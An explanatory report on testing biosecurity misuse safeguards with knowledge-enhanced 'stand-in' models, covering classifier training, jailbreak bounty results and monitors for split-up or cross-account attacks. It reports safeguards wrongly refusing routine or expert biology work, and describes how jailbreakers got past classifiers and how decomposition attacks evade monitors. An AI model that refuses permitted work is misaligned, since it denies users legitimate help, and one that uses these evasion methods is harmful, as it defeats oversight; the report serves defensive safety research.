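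Something similar happened in cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, many of the tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead in developing exploits. Some comparisons also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

The size of the virology test varies between reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 279-question version but leaves out 172 questions that need images, so its scores are based on 107 questions. Experts averaged 21.1 percent on the text-only questions. A projected score is therefore meaningful only if the developer also states the test's version, its answer format and whether it included images.

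The virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so it can show that a stand-in has the successor's laboratory knowledge but not that it has the hazardous facts. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test comes closer to measuring those facts because it covers work on the pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse. But models often refuse its questions. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 percent and GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent, so SecureBio could compare their knowledge only on the questions they answered, which may not be typical. Experimenters can avoid this problem by measuring knowledge on a helpful-only copy of the stand-in, then testing the safeguards on the version that still refuses.

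### Why an equal score may not mean an equal model

Suppose a current model scores 54 percent on the virology test and its successor is expected to score 65. The experimenter makes a stand-in by fine-tuning the current model on virology troubleshooting until it also scores 65. The successor will probably reach that score by getting better at biology in general, and at reasoning and reading images, while the stand-in may have improved only on the kinds of problem in its training data. The stand-in could then give weaker answers than the successor when a conversation moved to a related subject, so the output classifier would be tested on text unlike the successor's.

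NIST advises developers to keep evaluation questions out of the training data and to measure any overlap. That prevents a model from memorising the answers, but training on the same subject can still raise its score more than its general ability.

A single score also hides which questions a model gets right. If two models each answer 54 percent correctly, and success on a question by one is unrelated to success by the other, they will differ on about half the questions:

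(0.54 × 0.46) + (0.46 × 0.54) ≈ 0.50

Real models would differ less, because some questions are easier for all of them. But two models with the same total score can still have quite different gaps in their knowledge, and a safeguard may fail on only a few topics.

The fourth step of calibration, checking the stand-in on other tests, can reveal that it was matched too narrowly. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 2 points higher than its predecessor, the pre-release GPT-5.5, on the virology test, 4 points higher on a test of molecular biology methods and 15 points higher on World Class Bio. An experimenter who had built a stand-in for GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-5.5 and matched only the virology score would have added very little knowledge and missed most of the gain in specialist biology.

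Part of that 15-point gain may come from how SecureBio ran the tests. Its GPT-5.6 Sol report puts the improvement over GPT-5.5 at about nine points, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored around 59 percent, compared with the 53.2 percent SecureBio gave the pre-release version. That six-point difference is larger than the gain on the virology test. Experimenters therefore need to run the current model, the stand-in and any comparison models under the same conditions, as SecureBio does for its public dashboard.

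The experimenter should record the successor's expected score on each extra test before building the stand-in. Otherwise, they can explain away a poor result by deciding afterwards that the successor would have done poorly too. These expected scores are also forecasts, so a stand-in that matches all of them may still differ from the successor if the developer's expectations are wrong.

### Rehearsing on a model that already exists

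A stronger check is to build a stand-in for a model that the developer has already released. The experimenter adds knowledge to an older model until it matches the released one, then puts both behind the same safeguards. If the stand-in is good, the harmful answers that get through should be largely the same for both.

The check requires putting an enriched model behind a deployed safeguard stack. That experiment is only a proposal, so nobody appears to have published results from it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have the models and classifiers to run it.

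Comparing the total number of harmful answers would not be enough. In an invented example, an experimenter sends 200 harmful requests to each model, and 20 harmful answers from each get past the safeguards.

| | Newer model's answer gets through | Newer model's answer is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-in's answer gets through** | 12 | 8 |
| **Stand-in's answer is stopped** | 8 | 172 |

The two models agree on 184 requests, or 92 percent, but they would agree on about 82 percent by chance because the safeguards stop nearly everything. The harmful answers are a more informative comparison. The stand-in predicted 12 of the newer model's 20, and would have predicted about two by chance.

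The older model, without the added knowledge, should go through the same test. If it also predicts 12 of the newer model's 20 failures, as the stand-in did, the added knowledge did not improve the prediction. The newer model should go through the test twice, because language models can answer the same request differently each time. If its second run reproduces only 14 of the first run's 20 failures, then 12 is close to the best result any stand-in could achieve.

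Keeping the safeguards the same for both models is hard. SecureBio compared how often GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 refused dangerous requests but could draw no clear conclusion, because only GPT-5.4's score included OpenAI's filters. An experimenter can put the same classifiers around two models, but can't give them the same refusals. It makes sense to test helpful-only versions of both models behind the same classifiers first, then repeat the test with refusals in place.

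The classifiers should also date from before the newer model's release. Later ones may have been trained on its answers, an advantage that today's classifiers can't have over a future model. If the safeguards stop every answer, the two models will match perfectly, but the match will be uninformative. The experimenter could then compare the classifier's harmfulness scores for each pair of answers instead of its final decisions.

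Researchers can set the stand-in's level from a forecast that uses only information from before the newer model's release, or from the newer model's actual scores. The forecast version tests the whole procedure, while the other tests only whether a model with the right scores behaves like the real one behind safeguards. If the stand-in does well with the actual scores but badly with the forecast, the method of building it works and the forecasting needs improvement.

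A rehearsal would take time, and more capable models might appear before it was finished. Anthropic has had this problem with laboratory trials of its models' effect on human performance. The delay matters less for a rehearsal, because its purpose is to evaluate a method that developers can use again. But a method that worked for one pair of models might not work for the next, especially if the jump in capability was larger or came from a new kind of training. Testing several pairs, some one generation apart and some two, would show how quickly the match gets worse as the gap grows.

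NIST's guidance on risk assessment lists documents a developer might keep, including a comparison of past risk predictions with the actual impact of proxy models. Such a record would help a developer see how wrong forecasts usually are and decide how much margin to leave.

### How much margin to leave

Developers already leave some distance between what their tests show and the level they consider dangerous. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets alert thresholds below these levels, with a "safety buffer" in between, which should give warning if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. It may also move them if a model that triggers an alert turns out to be far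 from the critical level.

Other proposals add more warning points. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, an example for developers to adapt, places a threshold for general capability and several "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazardous ones. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes warning levels between Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model would reach one of these levels if it removed particular obstacles for an attacker, even if nobody had shown that it could help with a complete weapon.

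These buffers give a developer time, but they don't show whether its safeguards will work at the next level. Google says it may not choose specific mitigations until a model reaches a critical level, because it can't always anticipate which ones will suit models beyond the current frontier. With a stand-in, a developer could test mitigations while its model was still inside the buffer.

NIST recommends a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates and the risk it expects in the real world, with a larger margin where the harm is more severe or less certain. A developer could apply this to a stand-in by adding more knowledge than the future model is forecast to have. Forecasts based on past biology scores were off by 19 points on the virology test and about 11 on World Class Bio, so a margin of two or three points would be too small.

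A more knowledgeable stand-in isn't always a harder test of the safeguards. A classifier may recognise its answers more easily, and its refusals may be more selective. Safeguards that work with a stand-in much more knowledgeable than the forecast successor could still fail with a successor that is only slightly better than today's model.

Building several stand-ins would be safer, with one at the current level, one at the forecast level and one some way above it. If more harmful answers get through at each step, the developer can see roughly how much the model can improve before the safeguards become inadequate. If the number rises and then falls, the worst case is at an intermediate level, which a single stand-in built well above the forecast would have missed.

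### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can judge a calibration only if they know the forecast, the tests and the result that would count as a failure. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, not of the tests themselves.

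Several of the reporting requirements proposed by McCaslin and colleagues would suit a stand-in study. A report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which exact version of the model the developer tested, and which safety mitigations were active. It should compare the model with human experts or explain why it doesn't. It should also predict performance in the near future. Outside researchers could match a stand-in to that prediction, then check the developer's forecast once the next model came out. The report should also say what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong and whether the developer decided this in advance. If details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

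Developers fell some way short of this standard when it appeared. Reed and colleagues applied it to three earlier reports, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. None gave full details of how the developer had got the best performance out of the model, and none specified what would falsify its conclusions about capability. Unless a report specifies this, the developer can call almost any later result consistent with its forecast.

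STREAM covers tests of what a model can do. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations about the safeguards themselves. Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They should also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when someone does. Because a model's safeguards may differ between platforms, developers should report on each major version of the service separately. They should also explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings. The last two recommendations concern access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight where the developer relaxes restrictions for them.

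BioTIER, one candidate for a shared benchmark, tests whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests and answers safe ones. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts after its limited release and properly answered 99 percent of the safe ones. The best models refuse over 90 percent of the high-risk prompts. Readers can use these figures to compare today's products, but the figures describe each model only at its current level of knowledge.

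GovAI also asks developers to specify how safeguards will strengthen as a model's biological uplift increases within a capability tier. At present, two models in the same tier can have the same required safeguards even if one gives attackers much more help. A developer could commit to safeguards that take more effort to evade at each step up in uplift. Testing a series of stand-ins with increasing uplift would give the developer some evidence for choosing those steps before a successor model reached them, provided that a rehearsal on past models had shown that the stand-ins fail where real models do.

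## How are such models used to train and grade misuse classifiers?

Anthropic already uses one kind of altered model, the helpful-only model, to develop its Constitutional Classifiers. This model generates training examples for the classifiers, and its answers are the standard for judging what testers extract from the guarded model. Gaps in its knowledge can therefore weaken both the classifiers and the tests of them.

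### Writing the training data

A classifier needs many examples of harmful requests and answers, and a model with refusal training won't write them. Sharma and colleagues gave a helpful-only model their constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The model wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removed the accidental refusals that even a helpful-only model sometimes produces.

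The team then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods, alone and in combination. They also added harmless text from outside contractors to give the classifiers examples of ordinary requests.

The classifiers needed examples from the permitted categories as much as from the forbidden ones. Adding the helpful-only model's harmless examples to the contractors' text made the classifiers over 40 percent more robust. The harmless examples helped because the team sets each classifier's threshold so that it blocks few harmless requests. If a classifier confuses harmless and harmful text, the team has to raise the threshold, which lets more harmful text through.

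The team also had a helpful-only model write new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks. Many of these attacks got an answer that was harmful but didn't address the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept an attack only if its answer overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question asked plainly. To balance the attacks, they added about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects. They left all this material out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers' training data because some of the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories.

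A helpful-only model is a useful source of examples but a poor starting point for the classifier itself. Classifiers built from a model that had only been through pretraining did better than those built from a helpful-only model or one with refusal training, probably because the extra training had instilled standards of harm that conflicted with the constitution.

Anthropic uses a similar method to repair classifiers after someone finds a new jailbreak. Language models write variations on the reported attack, and the company trains a new classifier on them within about 40 minutes. In an experiment with roughly 16,000 prompts from human testing, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 to 0.53 percent, but the rate of wrongful blocks on difficult science questions, such as those in the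 biology part of GPQA, rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

### Turning answers into a rubric

Testers also need a way to decide whether a jailbroken answer is detailed enough to matter. Sharma and colleagues collected five helpful-only answers to each test question. A language model listed the key details in each answer, grouped them by topic, and merged the five lists into one rubric of details that several answers shared. The average helpful-only answer covered about two thirds of the topics in the merged rubric.

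The pass mark was a fraction of that average. If a rubric had 12 topics and the average helpful-only answer covered eight, a tester in Anthropic's first large exercise would have passed by covering four, half the average. In the automated tests, covering two would have been enough, provided that another language model classified the answer as addressing the question. An answer could score at most 12, whatever else it contained.

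The rubric measures how closely an answer resembles the helpful-only model's answers, rather than whether it is correct. If all five of the model's answers contain the same mistake, an answer that repeats it earns credit, and one that corrects it may not.

### The invited exercise

For the first exercise, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

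None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions at half the detail of the helpful-only model, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the helpful-only model, no report answered more than five, and the most successful person answered six across all their reports. At half detail, four reports answered the hardest question and over 30 answered the easiest.

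The classifiers were too strict for practical use and would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which makes the result less reassuring. However, the scores probably overstate what the testers obtained. In the most successful reports, testers either reworded a question until it seemed innocent or drew out very long answers, which scored points by mentioning many of the rubric's topics. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers much less useful than the helpful-only model's, even when the scores were fairly high.

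### The public challenge

Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four people passed all eight, and the fastest needed about 33 hours. Even a jailbreak that had worked before needed further work for each new question. People who had passed seven questions still needed at least three hours for the last one, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. A real attacker would have no such grader and might not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

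The table gives Anthropic's scores for each question, with averages calculated from them. The jailbreak column includes only answers that passed.

| Question | Pass mark | Average passing jailbreak | Average helpful-only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
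| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| **Average** | **4.4** | **4.8** | **7.0** |

Participants moved on once they had passed, and on six of the eight questions their average score was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. Those scores mostly reflect where Anthropic set the mark, so the overall results don't show that jailbreaks remove almost a third of the model's detail. Question 6 is better evidence that jailbreaks reduce detail, because participants went well past the mark and still scored far below the helpful-only model.

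On question 2, the jailbreak answers scored higher than the helpful-only ones, although Anthropic's text describes the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher. Anthropic left failed answers out of the jailbreak scores, which could account for the whole difference. For example, if five helpful-only answers scored 2, 4, 5, 5 and 6, their average would be 4.4, but the average of the four that reached the pass mark would be 5.0. The jailbreaks may therefore not have revealed anything that the helpful-only model didn't know.

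The helpful-only model's average is a typical score, so a good or lucky jailbreak can exceed it. The rubric sets the maximum score, and it gives no credit for correct details missing from the helpful-only model's answers.

### When the ceiling matters

The rubric is limited to what the model that supplied it knows. This limit does little harm when testers attack that same model, because a jailbreak can't normally extract facts the model doesn't have. It matters more when the guarded model is a successor, or a stand-in with added knowledge.

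In another invented example, today's helpful-only model gives eight useful details on a question, so the pass mark is four. A successor gives those eight and eight more, so a rubric made from its answers has a pass mark of eight. An attacker gets six details out of the successor. If all six are among the original eight, the attacker passes under the old rubric and fails under the new one, so updating the rubric makes the safeguards look better even though the attacker has learned the same details. If all six are among the new eight, the attacker scores zero under the old rubric.

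Neither rubric is enough alone, so an experimenter could score every answer against both. The experimenter could also report the number of details obtained along with the share of the helpful-only score, since half of a very knowledgeable model's answer may be more dangerous than all of a weaker model's.

The helpful-only model also limits which attacks developers test. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 questions written by a biology expert. The classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of the about 10,000 examples this produced, but Anthropic had again excluded questions disguised in ways too complex for a helpful-only model to answer. A later model might be able to answer some of them, and the test doesn't show whether the classifiers would block them.

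The training data limits the classifiers less than the rubric does, because they are language models and can recognise a dangerous subject without having seen every detail of it. In the same round of tests, the classifiers blocked the prompt or the answer for 72.3 percent of questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6 percent in WMDP. Anthropic didn't expect them to block everything, since both tests leave out the most hazardous questions. These figures suggest that the classifiers often block expert-level questions on sensitive subjects, whether or not the answers would be dangerous.

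Classifiers have more trouble telling dangerous material from harmless material when both are expert-level. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26 percent of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. They suspect that the harder questions were too advanced for the classifiers. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness.

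### Would a more knowledgeable source help?

A stand-in with added knowledge could write training examples and rubrics containing details that the current helpful-only model leaves out. Anthropic hasn't described trying this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests future work on improving training data with automated attacks or text closer to real traffic, neither of which requires a more knowledgeable model.

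The main risk is wrong labels. A stand-in fine-tuned on a narrow set of texts may state false details confidently. Such errors would probably do little damage to the training data, because an answer that tries to explain how to make a weapon belongs in the forbidden category even if one of its figures is wrong. They would do more damage to a rubric, because answers would then earn credit for repeating the false detail. Keeping only the details that several answers share removes occasional errors, but not those the stand-in makes every time.

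Wrongly labeling text as harmful can also affect legitimate users. An advanced answer about a dangerous project may consist mostly of ordinary research methods, with only a sentence or two making it hazardous. A classifier trained on many such answers might start blocking the methods themselves. Anthropic's rapid repairs caused a milder version of this problem by raising the rate of wrongful blocks on difficult science questions.

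The obvious experiment is to train two classifiers, one on examples written by the present helpful-only model and the other on examples written by the stand-in, keeping everything else the same. The experimenter would set their thresholds so that both block the same share of harmless expert text, then compare how much harmful expert text each one catches. Experts in the field would have to write or check the test set, because one written by the stand-in would favour the classifier trained on its examples.

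The classifiers would also have to be large enough to benefit from the stand-in's extra detail. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones were consistently more robust. Anthropic's deployed classifiers are smaller than those in its public challenge, so they might not benefit from some of that detail.

### Questions written by experts

People wrote the questions in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, which avoids the gaps of a source model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts by 15 specialists with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 of them for general users. Of these, 249 are on the most dangerous subjects, and 149 are on research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which verified scientists could be allowed to ask about. The other 144 prompts are harmless, though many touch on sensitive subjects.

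The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. If the developer's system didn't block the request outright, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained what the prompt had asked for. The table shows some results from the first round of tests.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
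| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 98% or more |
| gpt-oss-120b (best open-weight model) | 47.1% | 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98% or more |

Most of the harmless questions that the strictest models refused bordered on dangerous subjects. But stricter safeguards don't always lead to more refusals of harmless questions. When Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July, its refusals of dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its score on harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two points. Google's system had begun blocking requests before the model could answer them.

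Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's hardly changed. If an experimenter tested a stand-in and the original model weeks apart, shifts of this size could easily hide the effect of added knowledge or be mistaken for it.

BioTIER doesn't measure answer quality. A reply that contains what the prompt asked for counts as an answer even if it is incomplete or slightly wrong, so a model's answers could become more accurate without changing its score. Generic replies count as refusals, which can make a model that lacks specific knowledge look cautious. The benchmark also uses single, undisguised requests in English, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model would resist jailbreaks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists answer quality, jailbreaks and other languages among the planned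 additions. Combining these prompts with an expert-checked rubric would address the weaknesses of both methods.

A more knowledgeable stand-in might not fix one gap the benchmark has already revealed. One subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that subject. Developers may have left it out of their forbidden categories, or may disagree with SecureBio that it is dangerous. Extra detail in the training examples wouldn't help until developers added the subject to those categories.

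Another likely gap is hazards that a request doesn't mention. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on routine biology tasks and on tasks with a concealed hazard. LatchBio, a company involved in the study, reports in its blog post *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The study couldn't separate the classifiers' decisions from those of other safeguards. But another LatchBio post, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, attributes the pattern to safeguards that respond to a request's wording instead of the underlying biology, so they can miss a hazard in a protein structure file. A model with added hazardous knowledge could help by writing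 training examples whose danger is apparent only to someone who understands the science.

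## Can stand-ins test monitoring across conversations and accounts?

A monitor that judges one request at a time can miss a harmful task that someone has split into many requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used chatbots to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked the chatbots for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, so the fraud was visible only across many conversations.

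*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) measured the problem on 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, each divided into steps that look legitimate. Given only the first step, four safety classifiers flagged between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of the tasks. Given all the steps together, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27 percent and three Qwen3Guard models flagged 15 to 17 percent. The largest Qwen3Guard model has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but did no better. Classifying the steps together helped, but the classifiers still missed most of the tasks. They received only the instructions, and a monitor that also received the agent's actions might do better.

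Testing stateful monitoring requires questions that a model would refuse if asked directly, because otherwise an attacker has no reason to split them up. WMDP doesn't meet this condition, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9 percent of its questions. The questions must also be too hard for the free models an attacker already has.

### Three kinds of model

Brown and colleagues built a set of questions that meets both conditions, which they call Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. (Their paper is a revision of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.) They assume that the attacker has a weak, unrestricted model and can also send requests to a strong model that refuses harmful ones. They define misuse uplift as the difference the strong model makes:

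misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

If the weak model answers 25 percent of the questions correctly alone and 65 percent with help, the misuse uplift is 40 percentage points. This measures how much the help improves a model's performance, not a person's, but Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can be a cheap, imperfect substitute for someone without expertise.

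A third kind of model, which is strong and does not refuse, shows that the questions can be answered. GPT-4.1 wrote the candidate questions by making WMDP questions more dangerous, and each kind of model then filtered them.

| Filter | Models | A biology question stays if | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4.1 as writer | | 4,800 |
| Strong and willing | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, GPT-4.1 | All three choose the same answer | 4,042 |
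| Strong and refusing | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | The model refuses to answer | 1,227 |
| Weak and unrestricted | Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8x22B | The answer is wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The team kept about 1 percent of the candidates. The paper's appendix instead gives 7,500 candidates over three rounds, but the same final 50. The team also made 15 cybersecurity questions.

The answer key is based on agreement between models, not on experts, so, as with Anthropic's rubrics, it would contain any mistake that all three willing models made.

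### What fifty questions can show

With 50 questions, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 7 percentage points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

With so few questions, a 95 percent interval can extend 14 points either way. The paper's printed margins are only about 3 points or less, probably because they measure only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

The sample is large enough to show that decomposition succeeded, with the weak model doing far better when it had the strong models' answers to harmless-looking requests than it did alone, but it is too small to detect small differences reliably. Suppose replacing the strong model with a stand-in changed the result on 10 of the 50 questions. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between the two success rates would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a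 modest effect of added knowledge would be hard to distinguish from chance.

There is good evidence that the questions measure biological ability. Brown and colleagues tested ten models on biology questions from WMDP, MMLU and LAB-Bench and combined the results into one measure of strength. The models' ranking on the new benchmark closely matched their ranking on this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with only 0.11 for WMDP. With only ten models, the true WMDP figure could be much higher or lower, but the gap is wide and fits the other evidence that WMDP no longer separates strong models.

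The filters make a large uplift likely, however, because they keep only questions that the weak models got wrong. The uplift therefore applies to unusually difficult questions, not to harmful requests in general. It also depends on which weak model the attacker has. GPT-5's help added 10 points to the score of Qwen2.5-72B, which got 68 percent right alone, but nothing to that of Qwen3-235B, which got 73 percent. Llama-3.1-405B seemed to gain 37 points, but it had scored only 34 percent alone, partly because it refused some questions. An attacker would remove those refusals first, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

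### Monitoring one user

To test defences, Brown and colleagues had a weak model split both the new questions and ordinary WMDP questions into pieces. A monitor then had to identify which set each piece came from. Llama Guard 3, reading one piece at a time, had an AUC of only 0.60, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the data, with examples of both, raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, so the pieces remained harder to detect than jailbreaks.

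The team then judged users instead of individual requests. The simplest way is to read a user's most recent requests together, but this misses harmful requests if enough harmless ones follow. So the team had the fine-tuned Llama Guard score every request and kept a buffer of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones, however old. Another model reads these together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system denies the user's later requests.

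The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama Guard. A monitor therefore needs a capable model as well as a record of past requests.

The buffer raised many false alarms. At settings that caught 90 or 99 percent of the harmful cases, between 81 and 88 percent of its flags were wrong. Judging requests one at a time was still much worse. When one request in 400 was harmful, over 99 percent of the single-request monitor's flags were wrong.

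Each of these figures is the share of flags that are wrong (one minus the precision), although the paper calls them false-positive rates, a term that normally means the share of harmless users flagged. The same share of wrong flags can affect very different shares of ordinary users. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 10 of them attackers, and its monitor flags 50 people, including nine attackers. Then 82 percent of the flags are wrong, but only 0.4 percent of ordinary users are flagged. If 1,000 of the users were attackers and the monitor flagged 5,000 people, including 900 attackers, 82 percent of the flags would still be wrong, but 46 percent of ordinary users would be flagged. A developer can't tell from the benchmark's figures alone which situation they would face.

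### When the monitor raises the alarm

A flag is most useful when it arrives after there is real evidence of harm and before the harm is complete. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested the timing of flags in single conversations between a simulated user and an agent. Each harmful conversation had a marked window, from the agent's first commitment to a harmful act until it carried out the overall goal.

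When set to wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of harmless conversations, most monitors caught 78 to 96 percent of the split-up tasks. But their first flag fell inside the window in only 14 to 50 percent of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had better timing (33 to 50 percent) than most monitors that judged the conversation's topic.

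The monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent did no harm. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful action. With most of the models used as monitors, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies. A test with a helpful-only stand-in would miss this problem, so measuring false alarms realistically requires a stand-in with working refusals.

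One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their tools, so the conversations may be more uniform than real ones. The 10 percent allowance for false alarms is also far above what a public service could tolerate.

### Monitoring many accounts

A buffer for each user fails if the attacker spreads the task over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for related activity across all accounts. It works in stages:

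1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then places it in a group with similar activity from other accounts.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious items. If enough of them accumulate, or if the new request is suspicious in itself, a language model reads the related items together.
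4. That model decides whether to allow or refuse the request.

Comparing each request with group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Few requests reach the language model in the third stage, so the system added almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

The attacks in the test also paired a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, with a strong one, GPT-5.2. On its own, gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard security exercises, but it solved 37 to 40 percent when it could delegate parts of them to GPT-5.2. The researchers hid these attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations and compared their monitor with one that reads a single conversation at a time.

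| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor was consistently better, and it caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. But an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and the attacker might still complete the task. The monitor also refused 1.47 percent of the 27,200 harmless conversations, or about 400, when only 272 conversations were harmful. Its advantage narrowed as the amount of harmless traffic per attack grew, and a real service would have far more.

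Six testers with full knowledge of the system then attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed review, and that ambiguous old items stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variations of the same attempt across accounts. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

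### Accounts that cannot be linked

Grouping similar requests works less well if many honest users ask for the same things as the attacker. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. The attacker requests pieces of a task through accounts that the service can't connect, then combines the answers elsewhere. Their 91 synthetic programming tasks divide into 365 pieces, each harmless alone, and they collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces.

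Even a monitor that knows exactly what each answer provides can't see who will combine it with others. If attack requests look just like honest ones and the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the best possible defence leaves this success rate on the task it protects least:

attack success = max(0, 1 − *B* ÷ *D*)

Here *B* is the expected number of honest requests the monitor blocks. *D* is the total, across all tasks, of honest requests for the piece of each task that honest users request least often. Blocking that piece stops the task while blocking the fewest honest requests. In a version with one honest request for every piece, *D* is 91, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 91 of 365 honest requests, or 25 percent.

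The monitor can do better if honest users keep returning through recognisable accounts while attackers use new ones, because it can then treat new accounts as more suspicious. In the most favourable arrangement, it stopped every first attempt while blocking about 0.8 percent of honest requests. If honest users also arrived through new accounts, it had to block 17.5 percent. Even in the favourable case, attack success rose to 37 percent after two attempts and 92 percent after sixteen.

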